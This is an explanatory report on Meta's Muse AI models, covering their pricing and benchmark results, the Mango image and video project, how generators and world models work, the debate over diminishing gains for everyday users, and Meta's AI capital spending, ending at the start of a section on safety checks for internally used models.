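The ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44, two points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and cost $6.95 per task. GPT-6 Astra scored 13 points more than Muse Wonder for $6.24, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27. Meta had marketed Muse Spark as a bargain, but on these figures Muse Wonder was poor value for general use.

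The leading labs also kept improving their models. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 first and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second.

### How Muse Ember costs a third as much at the same prices

Muse Ember, the latest of these models, is a different kind of product. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends it for tasks that agents repeat constantly, such as calling tools, extracting data and reading long documents.

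Ember has the same input and output token prices as Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, and both models score 36 on the new index. But Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) found that Ember cost $0.14 per task and Haiku $0.41.

The difference comes partly from a third price, for "cached input". An agent works in many steps, and at each step the model needs the whole history of the task. The provider can store the part it has already processed and charge less when the model reuses it. Cached input makes up most of the cost of long agent tasks. Ember's price for it is $0.004 per million tokens, 60% less than Haiku's, which works out at $0.01. Ember also writes only about a third as many output tokens as Haiku.

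Suppose that an agent takes 200 steps and reuses 100,000 tokens at each one, or 20 million in all. With invented but plausible amounts for the rest, the bill looks like this:

| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Muse Ember |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million tokens of cached input | $0.20 | $0.08 |
| 200,000 tokens of new input | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Output (300,000 tokens for Haiku, 100,000 for Ember) | $0.15 | $0.05 |
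| Total | $0.37 | $0.15 |

Ember costs about two fifths as much as Haiku in this example. The measured cost was a third of Haiku's, so Ember probably also reused less text per task, perhaps because it needed fewer steps.

The saving is smaller if a customer can accept a score a point or two lower. Both companies let customers choose the model's effort level, and the $0.41 is for Haiku at its maximum. One setting lower, Haiku scores 34.3 for $0.25 and Ember scores 33.9 for $0.12, according to Meta's post. Ember then costs about half as much as Haiku, rather than a third.

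Ember's coding results are mixed. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, Ember scored 27.2% and Haiku 34.9%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Ember scored 40.9% and Haiku 32.8% when Artificial Analysis ran both models. Meta's own table uses the best published result with any supporting software, which raises Haiku's score to 39.2% and reduces Ember's lead to less than two points. Ember did better inside Muse Code, scoring 46 on the index of coding agents, while Haiku scored 37 in Anthropic's equivalent tool.

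Ember's clearest weakness is factual knowledge. It answered 21.1% of the questions correctly on a knowledge test, compared with 34.7% for Haiku and 50.5% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ember declined to answer 64% of the questions and got roughly three in five of the others right. Declining is sensible for an agent that can look things up, since a wrong answer early in a task may spoil the rest of it, but it is less useful to someone who just wants an answer.

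### Where Meta's models lead and trail

In late 2026, Meta's models were strongest at office work done by agents and at some long coding tasks. The table adds results from Meta's larger models. The figures for the coding tests DeepSWE and ProgramBench are Meta's own, as given in Le Fil IA's *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026), an automated summary of the launch. The other figures are from Artificial Analysis.

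| Work | Meta's model | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Professional documents (GDP.pdf) | Wonder Full 33%, the best result | All others lower |
| Banking tasks with tools, in September | Muse Spark 1.3 (partners' version) 52%, the best result | Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.6, 51% |
| Coding (DeepSWE) | Wonder Full 79.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 74.2, GPT-6 Astra 74.1 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | Muse Wonder and Ember, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon 78%, GPT-6 Astra 68% |
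| Coding (ProgramBench) | Muse Wonder 50.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 70.5 |

Meta led on one of the two coding tests and trailed on the other, partly because the table lists Wonder Full for one and the ordinary Muse Wonder for the other. Even so, trailing by 20 points on ProgramBench is hard to reconcile with a general claim to lead in coding. Meta's more specific claim, to lead in work by personal and professional agents, has better support, but Gemini was ten points ahead in business workflows and Meta led by only one point in banking tasks.

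### Who uses the models

Few people choose Meta's assistant, Meta AI, for its benchmark scores. In May 2025, when it ran on Llama 4, Zuckerberg told shareholders that it had a billion monthly users across the company's apps. That figure therefore reflects how many people use WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook far more than the quality of the model, and it predates everything the new lab has released.

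On 8 September 2026 Meta launched a more ambitious assistant, also named Muse, which can carry out tasks for its user. It works on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud, with a browser that the user can watch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It was available only in the United States at first. It has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and Wang expected the free version to be enough for the vast majority of users.

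Muse is an assistant with a long memory, so it can learn a lot about its user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says users can tell Muse to forget particular things, decide whether it may send email or only read it, and keep their conversations out of AI training. Meta also promised not to share those conversations with its advertising systems.

When Meta released Muse Wonder in October, it said the model would soon power parts of the assistant, starting with paying subscribers. Cost is a likely reason for starting with subscribers, since Muse Wonder costs about 50 times as much per task as Ember at Meta's own prices. Meta plans to use Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone else.

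## What was Mango, and what became of it?

Mango was the code name of an image and video model that Meta Superintelligence Labs was developing at the end of 2025. It very probably became Muse Image, an image generator, and Muse Video, a video generator. Meta released Muse Image and previewed Muse Video on 7 July 2026, two days before Muse Spark 1.1. No source confirms that Mango was among the models Bosworth talked about in January.

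### The December 2025 report

The Wall Street Journal revealed the name Mango on 18 December 2025, in a story by Meghan Bobrowsky (summarised in Ben's Bites' *Meta is developing a new image and video-focused AI model codenamed Mango*). Earlier that day, Wang and Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, had held an internal question-and-answer session. Meta was aiming to release both Mango and the text model Avocado in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta Reported to Develop New AI Image and Video Model Mango* (Sun, 2025).

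According to The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026*, Wang told staff that Mango would focus on visual material and Avocado on programming. He also said Meta was exploring "world models", which Ammon News' *Meta is developing a new image and video model* describes as models that understand visual information and can reason, plan and act. This was early research, with no product or date attached.

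Gülen (2025) points out in *Meta Platforms developing Mango AI for images and videos* that all of this came from people who spoke to the Journal. Meta announced nothing publicly at the time. The report is good evidence of what Meta intended, because it describes what two senior executives told their staff. It is weaker evidence about timing, since executives often give employees optimistic dates.

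### Why Meta wanted its own generator

Meta was behind in a fast-moving market. Google's Veo 3 had been producing video with matching sound since May 2025. Google's image model Nano Banana Pro, which The Decoder called impressive for how precisely it followed prompts, came out in November, and OpenAI answered with GPT Image 1.5 a few weeks later. OpenAI also had Sora, a video model with its own social app.

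Meta had an app of the same kind but relied on other companies' models to run it. In September 2025 it launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and The Decoder reported that it was working on the feed with Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, which specialise in image generation. Wang had announced a licensing deal with Midjourney in August, saying that Meta would build its own models and also work with the best companies in the industry. Quartz (2026) reports that outside suppliers, including these two, also generated the images in the Meta AI assistant.

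Under this arrangement, Meta has to pay another company for a feature it wants to offer to billions of people, and its rivals can buy much the same thing. A supplier can also run short, as happened earlier in 2026, when Google cut off part of the Gemini capacity that Meta had contracted for because Google lacked computing power. According to Quartz, this set back some of Meta's internal projects, and the company asked employees to use fewer tokens. Meta had already begun work on Mango by then, so the shortage can't have been the original motive.

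Advertising was probably another reason. Meta makes nearly all its money from ads, and an advertiser who can generate 20 versions of a picture in Meta's own software has less reason to go elsewhere.

### How a generator turns noise into a video

Meta has not published the design of Muse Image or Muse Video, but it described an earlier system, Movie Gen, in a technical paper in October 2024. Many generators work in a similar way. Movie Gen's video model has 30 billion parameters and makes clips of up to 16 seconds at 16 frames per second, or 256 frames.

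A clip of that length contains far too many numbers for a large model to handle directly, so Meta trained a separate, smaller network called an autoencoder. One half compresses the clip and the other half reconstructs it, and training makes the reconstruction as close to the original as possible. The sizes for a square clip are as follows.

| | Original clip | Compressed clip |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in time | 256 | 32 |
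| Height | 768 | 96 |
| Width | 768 | 96 |
| Numbers at each point | 3 (red, green, blue) | 16 |
| Total | 453 million | 4.7 million |

The large model works only on the compressed version, which is about a hundredth of the original size. It treats an image as a single-frame video, so it can learn from both. Meta trained it on roughly a billion images and 100 million videos.

Next, the model learns to turn noise into a picture. During training, the software takes a real compressed clip and mixes it with random numbers. If *t* is the share of the real clip, running from 0 to 1, then (leaving out a tiny constant)

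mixture = (1 − *t*) × noise + *t* × clip

The model receives the mixture, the value of *t* and a caption describing the clip. It has to predict the direction from the noise to the clip, which is clip − noise. Suppose one of the 4.7 million numbers is 5 in the real clip and 1 in the noise. A quarter of the way from the noise to the clip, the mixture is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2, and the correct direction is 5 − 1 = 4. Following that direction for the remaining three quarters adds 0.75 × 4 = 3, which brings the number to 5.

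To make a new clip, the software starts from pure noise and the user's prompt. The model predicts a direction, the software moves a short way along it, and the model predicts again from the new position. This usually takes dozens of steps. A single jump would not work, because thousands of different clips could fit the prompt at the start, and the model's prediction is roughly their average, which would look like a blur. Each step rules out some of these clips until only one is left. The second half of the autoencoder then converts it into ordinary video.

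The prompt influences every step, and developers often strengthen that influence with a technique called guidance. The model makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it, and the software exaggerates the difference. Too little guidance produces pictures that leave out part of the request, while too much tends to make them look garish or unnatural.

A video model also has to keep details consistent between frames. If it made each frame separately, a dog's collar might be red in one frame and blue in the next. Movie Gen makes all the frames together. It divides the compressed clip into 73,728 patches, and every layer of the model can process each patch using information from all the others, including those in earlier and later frames. The model can therefore keep the collar the same colour throughout the clip.

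That takes a lot of computation. With 73,728 patches, each layer compares about 5.4 billion pairs, and a clip twice as long has four times as many. This is a large part of why generated clips tend to last seconds rather than minutes.

Meta used Movie Gen mostly for research. Addify reported that Movie Gen inspired a video restyling tool that Meta launched in 2025 in the United States and more than a dozen other countries, at first with only preset prompts.

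### How a world model differs

A video generator has to produce a clip that looks right and fits the prompt, while a world model has to predict what will happen next if a particular action is taken in the present situation. A generator asked for a video of a cup near the edge of a table can acceptably show the cup either falling or staying put. A world model that controls a robot must predict that pushing the cup five centimetres to the left is safe but pushing it five centimetres to the right will break it.

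A system can use such predictions to plan. It predicts the results of many possible sequences of actions and picks the sequence whose result is closest to the goal. Then it carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

When Wang spoke to staff, Meta already had a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, which it had released in June 2025. Its researchers trained the model on more than a million hours of video, then adapted it with about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Given a picture of the desired result, it could guide robot arms to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, even in laboratories that were not in its training data. The model predicts an abstract summary of the future scene rather than an image of it, so it does not have to work out irrelevant details such as how every leaf on a tree will move.

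The two types overlap. A generator has to learn something about how objects move, and developers can train one to respond to actions. Google did this with Genie 3, which lets a user walk around in a scene as the model generates it. But a convincing clip can still contain incorrect physics, which makes it a poor basis for planning. Meta's July announcement did not mention world models, so Mango as released was a generator, and the research Wang described in December remained separate or unfinished.

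### What Meta released in July

Jiahui Yu led the work on Muse Image, according to *余家辉交卷！Meta MSL连发图像/视频模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Yu was one of the eleven recruits named in Zuckerberg's June 2025 memo, and had worked at OpenAI and Google on models that handle images as well as text.

Meta claimed only that Muse Image was the new lab's first image generator. Quartz calls it the first that Meta built itself, which is wrong, since Movie Gen could also make images and Meta had published other image generators before it.

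Muse Image's main novelty is that it works as an agent. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) says the model can search the web, write and run code, and inspect its own drafts before it delivers a picture. It can also plan jointly with Muse Spark.

QR codes show why this helps. A generator that has learned what QR codes look like will produce a convincing one, but a phone probably won't read it, because almost every square has to be right. Muse Image instead writes a short program that calculates the exact code, then uses the result as a reference for the picture. In one of Meta's examples, it generated a working code for the Meta AI website, checked that it scanned, and placed it on a poster in a comic-style scene. It handles graphs the same way. It also looked up the science before drawing a diagram of how the Moon formed.

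The model also corrects its own mistakes. Its first draft of a mock magazine page about a mathematical proof left the division sign out of the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and the model then added it. Meta says it did not design this behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewarded better images, and the model learned to check its drafts because doing so improved the results.

Using more computing power per picture improved the results. Generating several images and keeping the best one helped only briefly, while using the same amount of computing power for reasoning kept helping. That makes sense, because a model that is wrong about how the Moon formed, for example, will probably repeat the mistake in every draft. These findings come from Meta's internal comparisons, and the post doesn't describe the prompts or judges.

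Outside evidence comes from Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. On 5 July, Muse Image ranked second in generating images from text, editing single images and combining several images. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked above it and Google's Nano Banana models ranked below it, QbitAI notes. Muse Video ranked third in generating video from text, behind Google's Gemini Omni Flash and Seedance 2.0 from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

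These are strong results for a first attempt, and better than any that Muse Spark achieved in general rankings in April. A popular vote is more meaningful for pictures than for text, because pictures are largely meant to please people. But few voters will check whether an attractive diagram is accurate. The votes were also cast at least two days before the launch, so Meta was quoting early scores of the kind Arena treats as preliminary.

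Muse Image launched in the Meta AI app and on its website, in Instagram Stories in the United States, and on WhatsApp in a few countries. It is free for ordinary use, and subscribers can make more images. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that advertisers would get it within weeks, and Facebook and Messenger users soon. One feature redesigns a photographed room with real products, including second-hand furniture listed on Facebook Marketplace. A rival without a marketplace would find this hard to copy. Meta was also reducing its reliance on Midjourney, an outside supplier, according to a Financial Times report cited in EMARKETER's *Meta brings Muse Image to Instagram and WhatsApp*.

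Muse Video was only a preview. It shares its pretraining with Muse Image and produces sound along with the picture, whereas Movie Gen needed a second model for sound. Meta admitted that it was still weak at matching sound to action and at fast, physically accurate movement. It may also have had trouble keeping the number of objects constant, since one prompt Meta published is for a duck with exactly five ducklings and includes the instruction to "never add, remove, duplicate or change the number". Several of the prompts are for a continuous clip of about ten seconds, so the lab had apparently not prioritized long videos.

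In November, Wang announced that users could turn their personal Muse avatar into a dancing video for Instagram Stories, according to Tom's Guide (*Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now*). Muse Video, or something derived from it, presumably makes those videos.

### Consent and watermarks

At launch, users could tag any public Instagram account and have Muse Image use that person's photos in a new picture. The feature was on by default, so people who objected had to opt out. The talent agency CAA demanded that Meta get "clear, documented consent" first. Wang told Axios that the company was "being thoughtful about what the next steps for that product should be" (*Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, 2026). On 10 July, three days after the launch, Meta removed the feature and said that it had "missed the mark".

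Meta's other safeguard is Content Seal, an invisible watermark. Systems like this generally change an image very slightly, in a pattern that a detection program can find. Meta says the mark survives cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots, and it offered a preview of a tool that lets people check an image for the mark. It planned to add the mark to video later.

The watermark can show that a picture came from Meta's model, but a picture without it may still be AI-generated, because another company's generator may have made it. In the July post, Meta promises the mark only for images made in the Meta AI app and on its website, and does not mention those made in Instagram or WhatsApp. Meta also says the mark survives editing, but gives no error rates to support this. A watermark would not have satisfied CAA, whose complaint was about permission rather than deception.

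### Was this Mango, and did it exist in January?

Meta does not use the name Mango in its two July posts. According to Quartz, the broadcaster CNBC reported that Mango was the original code name of Muse Image. The evidence that Muse Video was also part of Mango is indirect but good. The Journal had described Mango as a model for both images and video, and Meta built Muse Video on the same base as Muse Image. If both are Mango, the image model missed its target of the first half of 2026 by a week, and the video model missed it by longer.

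It is harder to say whether Mango was among the models delivered in January. The best argument that it was is that Reuters wrote of "models" in the plural, and Mango was the only other model the press expected from the lab in the same half-year. The lab could also have finished the shared base by then and spent the following months on post-training. The Avocado Mango version that testers spotted in March suggests that something was working fairly soon after Davos.

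But Heath mentioned only one new model, and press accounts of the internal memo written the day before Davos cover only Avocado. Meta released Muse Spark 11 weeks after Bosworth's remarks and Muse Image almost 24 weeks after them, when the video model was still unfinished. Mango was therefore probably at an earlier stage than Avocado in January, though some employees may already have been trying a rough version.

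## Are big AI improvements over for everyday users?

Big improvements for everyday users are probably not over, although Bosworth had a point about simple questions. A chatbot that already answers nearly all of them correctly has little room to improve, and few people would notice if it did. But AI still makes mistakes with pictures and difficult health questions, and it is only starting to complete errands reliably, so ordinary people could still see large improvements in those areas.

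### What Bosworth said

The phrase "big leaps for everyday users may be over" comes from the headline of The Decoder's article on the Davos remarks. The article itself was milder, paraphrasing Bosworth as saying that, for everyday queries, the improvements between generations such as GPT-4 and GPT-5 were getting smaller. Neither The Decoder nor Reuters nor Axios quoted him as saying the leaps were over.

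He made his remarks at the Reuters briefing and in an interview at Axios House, the news site's venue in Davos. Axios' *In Davos, the AI bubble is always someone else's problem* covers what he said there about spending. The table separates his own words from reporters' paraphrases.

| Point | Bosworth's words | Reporters' paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | "things that you ask every day with your family, your kids" | Models already answer these (Dastin) |
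| Smaller gains | — | Everyday answers improve less with each generation (The Decoder) |
| Complex uses | — | Legal analysis, health diagnostics and personalisation still gain a lot (The Decoder) |
| Products | — | The next two years are important for bringing consumer products to market (Dastin) |
| Spending | "We don't regret railroads, telecom fiber" | Plenty of companies won't survive to benefit (Axios) |

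The argument is that models already answer most people's questions, so a smarter model makes less difference to them than it once did, though it still makes a difference in complex work. On this view, companies should therefore spend 2026 and 2027 turning the models into products that people want, and the industry's enormous investment will eventually pay off, even if many of the investing companies fail.

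The argument allows for continued AI progress. In July Bosworth told Kantrowitz that he expected models to keep getting more intelligent as computing power grew, "but human tasks don't have infinite intelligence demands". He thought ordinary levels of intelligence were enough for many tasks.

### Do models already answer everyday questions?

The best recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

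The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, which supports Bosworth's view. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout. The Google researchers also used a stricter score, which requires a model to succeed across repeated tries and the related questions. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%.

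Arithmetic explains part of this drop. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly has only an 89% chance of getting all four of four independent questions right. The top five models reached 100% on a lenient score that allowed several attempts, so they could usually solve these problems but did not do so every time.

The exam probably exaggerates how often people run into such failures. Its designers began with social media posts about AI blunders. They kept an original question only if a failure would look absurd and at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. People don't choose their own questions to make a model fail, and they rarely need help with tasks like naming the colours of the letters in a neon sign.

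But the exam may also make the AI that people use look better than it is. The top five models are among the best of November 2026, ten months after Bosworth spoke, and many free services use smaller, faster ones. The lowest consistency score among the 12 representative models that Kelly and colleagues singled out was 18.6%.

Misreading pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. This is a particular problem for Meta because its smart glasses have a camera and a built-in assistant, and Bosworth wants the AI to observe what is around the wearer. Someone who asks the glasses which of two jars contains nuts is relying on the kind of perception that the models do least reliably.

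Everyday questions can be hard. Bosworth's example was what people ask with their families and children, and a parent may well ask whether a child's rash needs a doctor. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, yet The Decoder's summary lists health among the specialised uses that still improve a lot. If health answers do improve a lot, hundreds of millions of ordinary users stand to benefit. Those answers had room to improve in April, when the best score in Meta's own comparison on HealthBench Hard was 42.8%.

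### Why each new model seems a smaller step

Gains in accuracy have to shrink as a model approaches 100%. The invented figures below show how this can happen while the technology improves steadily.

| Generation | Good answers | Gain | Bad answers for someone who asks ten questions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | — | Three a day |
| Second | 90% | 20 points | One a day |
| Third | 97% | 7 points | About two a week |
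| Fourth | 99% | 2 points | About three a month |

Each generation removes roughly two thirds of the remaining bad answers. A user would welcome the second generation at once but might never notice the fourth. Suppose someone asks the 97% model and the 99% model 50 questions each. The weaker model has a 22% chance of making no mistakes, and the stronger one has a 39% chance of making at least one. In practice the difference is even harder to see, because people don't spot every wrong answer.

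GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, fits this pattern. It comes with software that determines whether a question needs reasoning. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Big Technology, Kantrowitz's newsletter, that GPT-5 would "dramatically outperform" the company's existing models when given time to think. He said only that its answers without that time were typically better than those of a model like GPT-4.1. Most everyday questions need little thought, so by Lightcap's account they would gain least.

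The way developers now improve models may also favour complex work. Newport argued in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* that companies saw diminishing returns from larger pretraining runs after GPT-4 and turned to post-training instead. Lightcap, quoted by Axios during the dispute over GPT-5, denied that returns on pretraining had diminished, but agreed that post-training was promising and said that OpenAI was "just starting to scratch the surface". Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which is possible in mathematics and programming but not for a question like how to cheer up a bored six-year-old.

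Events since January support Bosworth's claim that AI would keep improving at difficult work. Kelly and colleagues contrast AI's failures in their exam with its recent results on two famous mathematical problems, the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Few households will have noticed any benefit from either. In September Sam Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody". He had a reason to exaggerate, because he was about to release a new model, but the mathematical results suggest he was not exaggerating much. Even so, a model can be far more capable without giving noticeably better answers to everyday questions, such as how to boil an egg.

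A better test of what people notice would be to have ordinary users put their own questions to an old model and a new one, then choose the better answer without knowing which model wrote it. Arena's public votes come close to this, but people who choose to spend their time testing chatbots may not be typical users, and votes for Llama 4 showed that they also reward a lively style. A vote for the newer model would not prove that its answer was more accurate.

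### Are errands the next big leap?

Small gains in reliability matter when a task has many steps. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is *p*²⁰.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.7% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A user would barely notice accuracy rising from 97% to 99% in single answers, but on multi-step tasks that gain can turn an agent that fails almost half the time into one that usually succeeds.

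Grocery shopping is an example. In December 2025 OpenAI added the delivery service Instacart to ChatGPT. Evans (2025), who writes a technology newsletter, described how someone might photograph a recipe and the inside of the fridge, then ask ChatGPT to buy whatever was missing. He thought this was "easier said than done". The model has to read the recipe, recognise what is in the fridge, and judge whether half a carton of milk is enough. Then it has to find each missing item in the shop, choose substitutes and fill in the order. Several of these steps depend on reading pictures, the weak point in Humanity's First Exam.

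Real steps are not independent, which can raise or lower the success rate. A good agent checks its work. If it repairs half its mistakes, the 97% agent completes the errand 74% of the time and the 99% agent 90% of the time, so the gap between them narrows. But an agent that misreads the recipe at the start will carry out all the later steps correctly and buy the wrong food. A failed errand is also more trouble than a bad answer, because someone has to return the shopping.

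An agent that could do this dependably would be a big improvement for ordinary users, because it would do work for them that a chatbot only gives advice about. Such an improvement would be consistent with Bosworth's argument, which was about answers to everyday queries, but not with the headline.

By July he did not think that agents had reached ordinary people. He told Kantrowitz that agents were powerful but hard to build and maintain, and that they "drift over time". He said AI in daily life was "too fussy". He had set up an agent in a WhatsApp chat for himself and his wife, but she never used it. She asked him to do things instead, and he went to the agent.

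Bosworth presented this mainly as a product problem, and a better interface would help his wife. But an agent that drifts is also unreliable, and better models may be the only way to fix that. He accepted that agents also needed great models. Meta's Muse assistant, launched in September, will show whether many people want an agent they don't have to build themselves.

### Does the product matter more than the model?

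This part of the argument suited Meta, whose best released model in January was Llama 4 but whose apps reached billions of people. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that success required a model, a product, distribution and a good consumer experience. He said Meta had all four and most competitors had only one. Most people at OpenAI, whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, would probably disagree that their company has only one.

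Bosworth still had a reasonable case for predicting that consumers would soon care no more about whether they were using version 4.7 or 4.8 of a model than about which database a website runs on. Meta itself rents models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for some of its work, and any competitor with enough money can do the same. When everybody can get a good model, people will choose a service for other reasons, such as whether it knows their plans and works with their other apps.

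GPT-5's launch is evidence against that prediction, because some users evidently did care which model they had. OpenAI abruptly withdrew its older models, and Altman later said the company had learned its lesson, according to Platformer. Those users may have missed a familiar personality more than any particular ability, which would fit Bosworth's argument better, since he also believes personality matters.

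Meta's own product was not an obvious strength either. Meta launched the Meta AI app almost two and a half years after ChatGPT, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Consumer AI App Has Persistent Flaws Months After Debut* (2025) called it "an under-personalized and inconsistent experience". Llama 4 may have caused some of the inconsistency, so even here it is difficult to separate the product's flaws from the model's.

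Another of Bosworth's remarks at Axios House suggests that he expected everyday answers to keep improving. Defending the use of people's questions to train AI, he said that if this training makes future answers better, then by not allowing it "you really run the risk of actually robbing future consumers of value", Axios reported. Consumers would lose very little by refusing if everyday answers had nearly stopped improving. Meta wants this data, so he had a motive for the remark, and he added that consumers would decide how much access they were comfortable with.

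He also said that people were buying Meta's glasses for the AI features and keeping them for other things they did well, such as taking photos and playing music. That supports his emphasis on products, but it also means the AI still has to be good enough to attract buyers.

### Will the spending pay off?

If existing models are good enough for most people, it is not obvious why Meta should spend so much on better ones. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) collected data on capital spending by Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle, which together account for most investment in AI infrastructure.

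| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $31 billion | $39 billion | $72 billion | $135 billion |
| All five companies | $155 billion | $226 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion |
| Five companies' total as a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The shares are approximate because the companies also invest outside the United States. When Bosworth spoke, Zuckerberg had said only that Meta's 2026 spending would be "notably larger" than in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). By October, Meta expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The article cited an S&P Global forecast that spending on technology infrastructure would reach $1.2 trillion in 2027.

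Bosworth's argument offers some reasons for spending this much, though none of them shows that the amount is right. Meta has to run its models for billions of people, which takes a lot of computing power even if the models never improve, and agents use far more of it than single answers do. He also told Kantrowitz that having a competitive model of its own limits what other companies can charge Meta for theirs.

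#### The evidence from Meta's accounts

In October, Zuckerberg said in Meta's third-quarter results that "our investments are paying off" (Meta, 2026). Revenue had risen 26% in a year to $64.6 billion. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that Meta showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each. AI that chooses posts and ads better can raise both figures by keeping people in the apps longer and selling more for advertisers.

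Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of that revenue. Everything else Meta sells, including glasses, headsets and AI subscriptions, brought in about $1.5 billion, while capital spending in the same three months was $34.9 billion. So far, only the AI that selects ads has clearly paid off. Assistants such as Muse may help indirectly by keeping people in Meta's apps, but sales of AI to consumers fall far short of covering the cost.

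Operating profit fell 37% to $13 billion, mostly because of a legal settlement over young people's safety. Without the settlement, Gerut reports, profit would have been $22.9 billion, about 12% more than a year earlier. Costs would still have grown by about 36%, faster than revenue. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Capital spending rose by more than that drop, so Meta would still have had money left over if that spending had stayed at the previous year's level.

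These results are compatible with Bosworth's long view, but they can't confirm it because most of the spending is too recent. A data centre that Meta builds in 2026 may earn money for years, and Meta can afford to wait longer than a company without an advertising business.

Wachter and Wachter calculated what the companies would have to expect for the investment to make sense. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants rises in proportion to its productivity. If the last dollar invested only just breaks even, the surge in spending implies that the companies expect AI to make the sector about 2.7 times as productive. The implied extra growth in GDP by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points, depending on whether further booms follow. The calculation assumes that the companies are acting rationally, so it doesn't test whether their expectations are right. Wachter and Wachter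 warn in the abstract that the firms "risk bankruptcy" unless expected profits grow to match.

#### Railways and telecom cables

Bosworth defended the spending by comparing it to earlier building booms, such as railroads and telecom fibre. He said that "we have ended up feeling great about" every such build-up in history. He expected "consumers and societies" to benefit from the "land grab" for power, data centres and chips.

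Investors in those booms would have disagreed. During Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, companies raised huge sums for new lines, and many shareholders lost heavily when prices collapsed, but passengers kept much of the network. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fibre than anyone needed. Mihaljevic, an investor who thinks technology companies may be repeating the mistake, writes that this produced "catastrophic oversupply and collapsing prices". Collapsing prices are good for customers, though, and the cheap fibre later carried a great deal of internet traffic. This supports Bosworth's argument better than any other outcome would have, even though it ruined the builders.

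AI investment is already larger relative to the economy than telecom investment was during its boom. Wachter and Wachter put the telecom peak at about 1.5% of GDP, compared with the 2.4% forecast for AI in 2026. If AI is overbuilt to the same degree, the losses could be larger too.

AI chips also become outdated within several years, while a railway line or a buried cable can be useful for decades. If demand arrives ten years late, most of today's chips will be worth little, though the buildings and power supplies will last longer. Sridhar Ramaswamy, the chief executive of the data company Snowflake, told an Axios House audience that a bubble which revived the power sector would be "a net positive for all of us". The comparison with railways and cables therefore fits the buildings and power supplies Meta is buying better than it fits the chips.

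AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, which shows that investors had become less confident about the returns. The fall does not refute Bosworth, since he had said in January that plenty of companies would fail, and railways and fibre proved useful after their crashes. But his argument is hard to refute with evidence from the next few years, because executives at Davos were talking about a payoff over decades.

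Executives in Davos gave Axios different answers about who would suffer most in a crash. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, thought OpenAI and Anthropic were most at risk, while Google pointed to its many sources of income. Ramaswamy said the whole stock market would fall, including his own company. A crash could also hurt everyday users' savings and jobs, and in the short run they could easily lose more than they would gain from cheaper AI.

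## What safety checks and laws cover a model used only inside a company?

Companies mostly do their own safety checks on models they use only internally. When Meta's employees first tried the new model in January 2026, the main safeguard was a safety framework that Meta had written. California already had a law that covered internal use, but it applied only to models trained with an enormous amount of computing power, and Meta's model may not have reached that threshold.

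### Why internal use matters

Internal deployment means that a company's own staff or automated systems use a model that the public cannot. Employees may ask it to write code or analyse data, and software may run it as an agent with nobody watching each step. Outsiders can't test the model until it is released. In this case, about three months passed between the delivery in January and the public release on 8 April.

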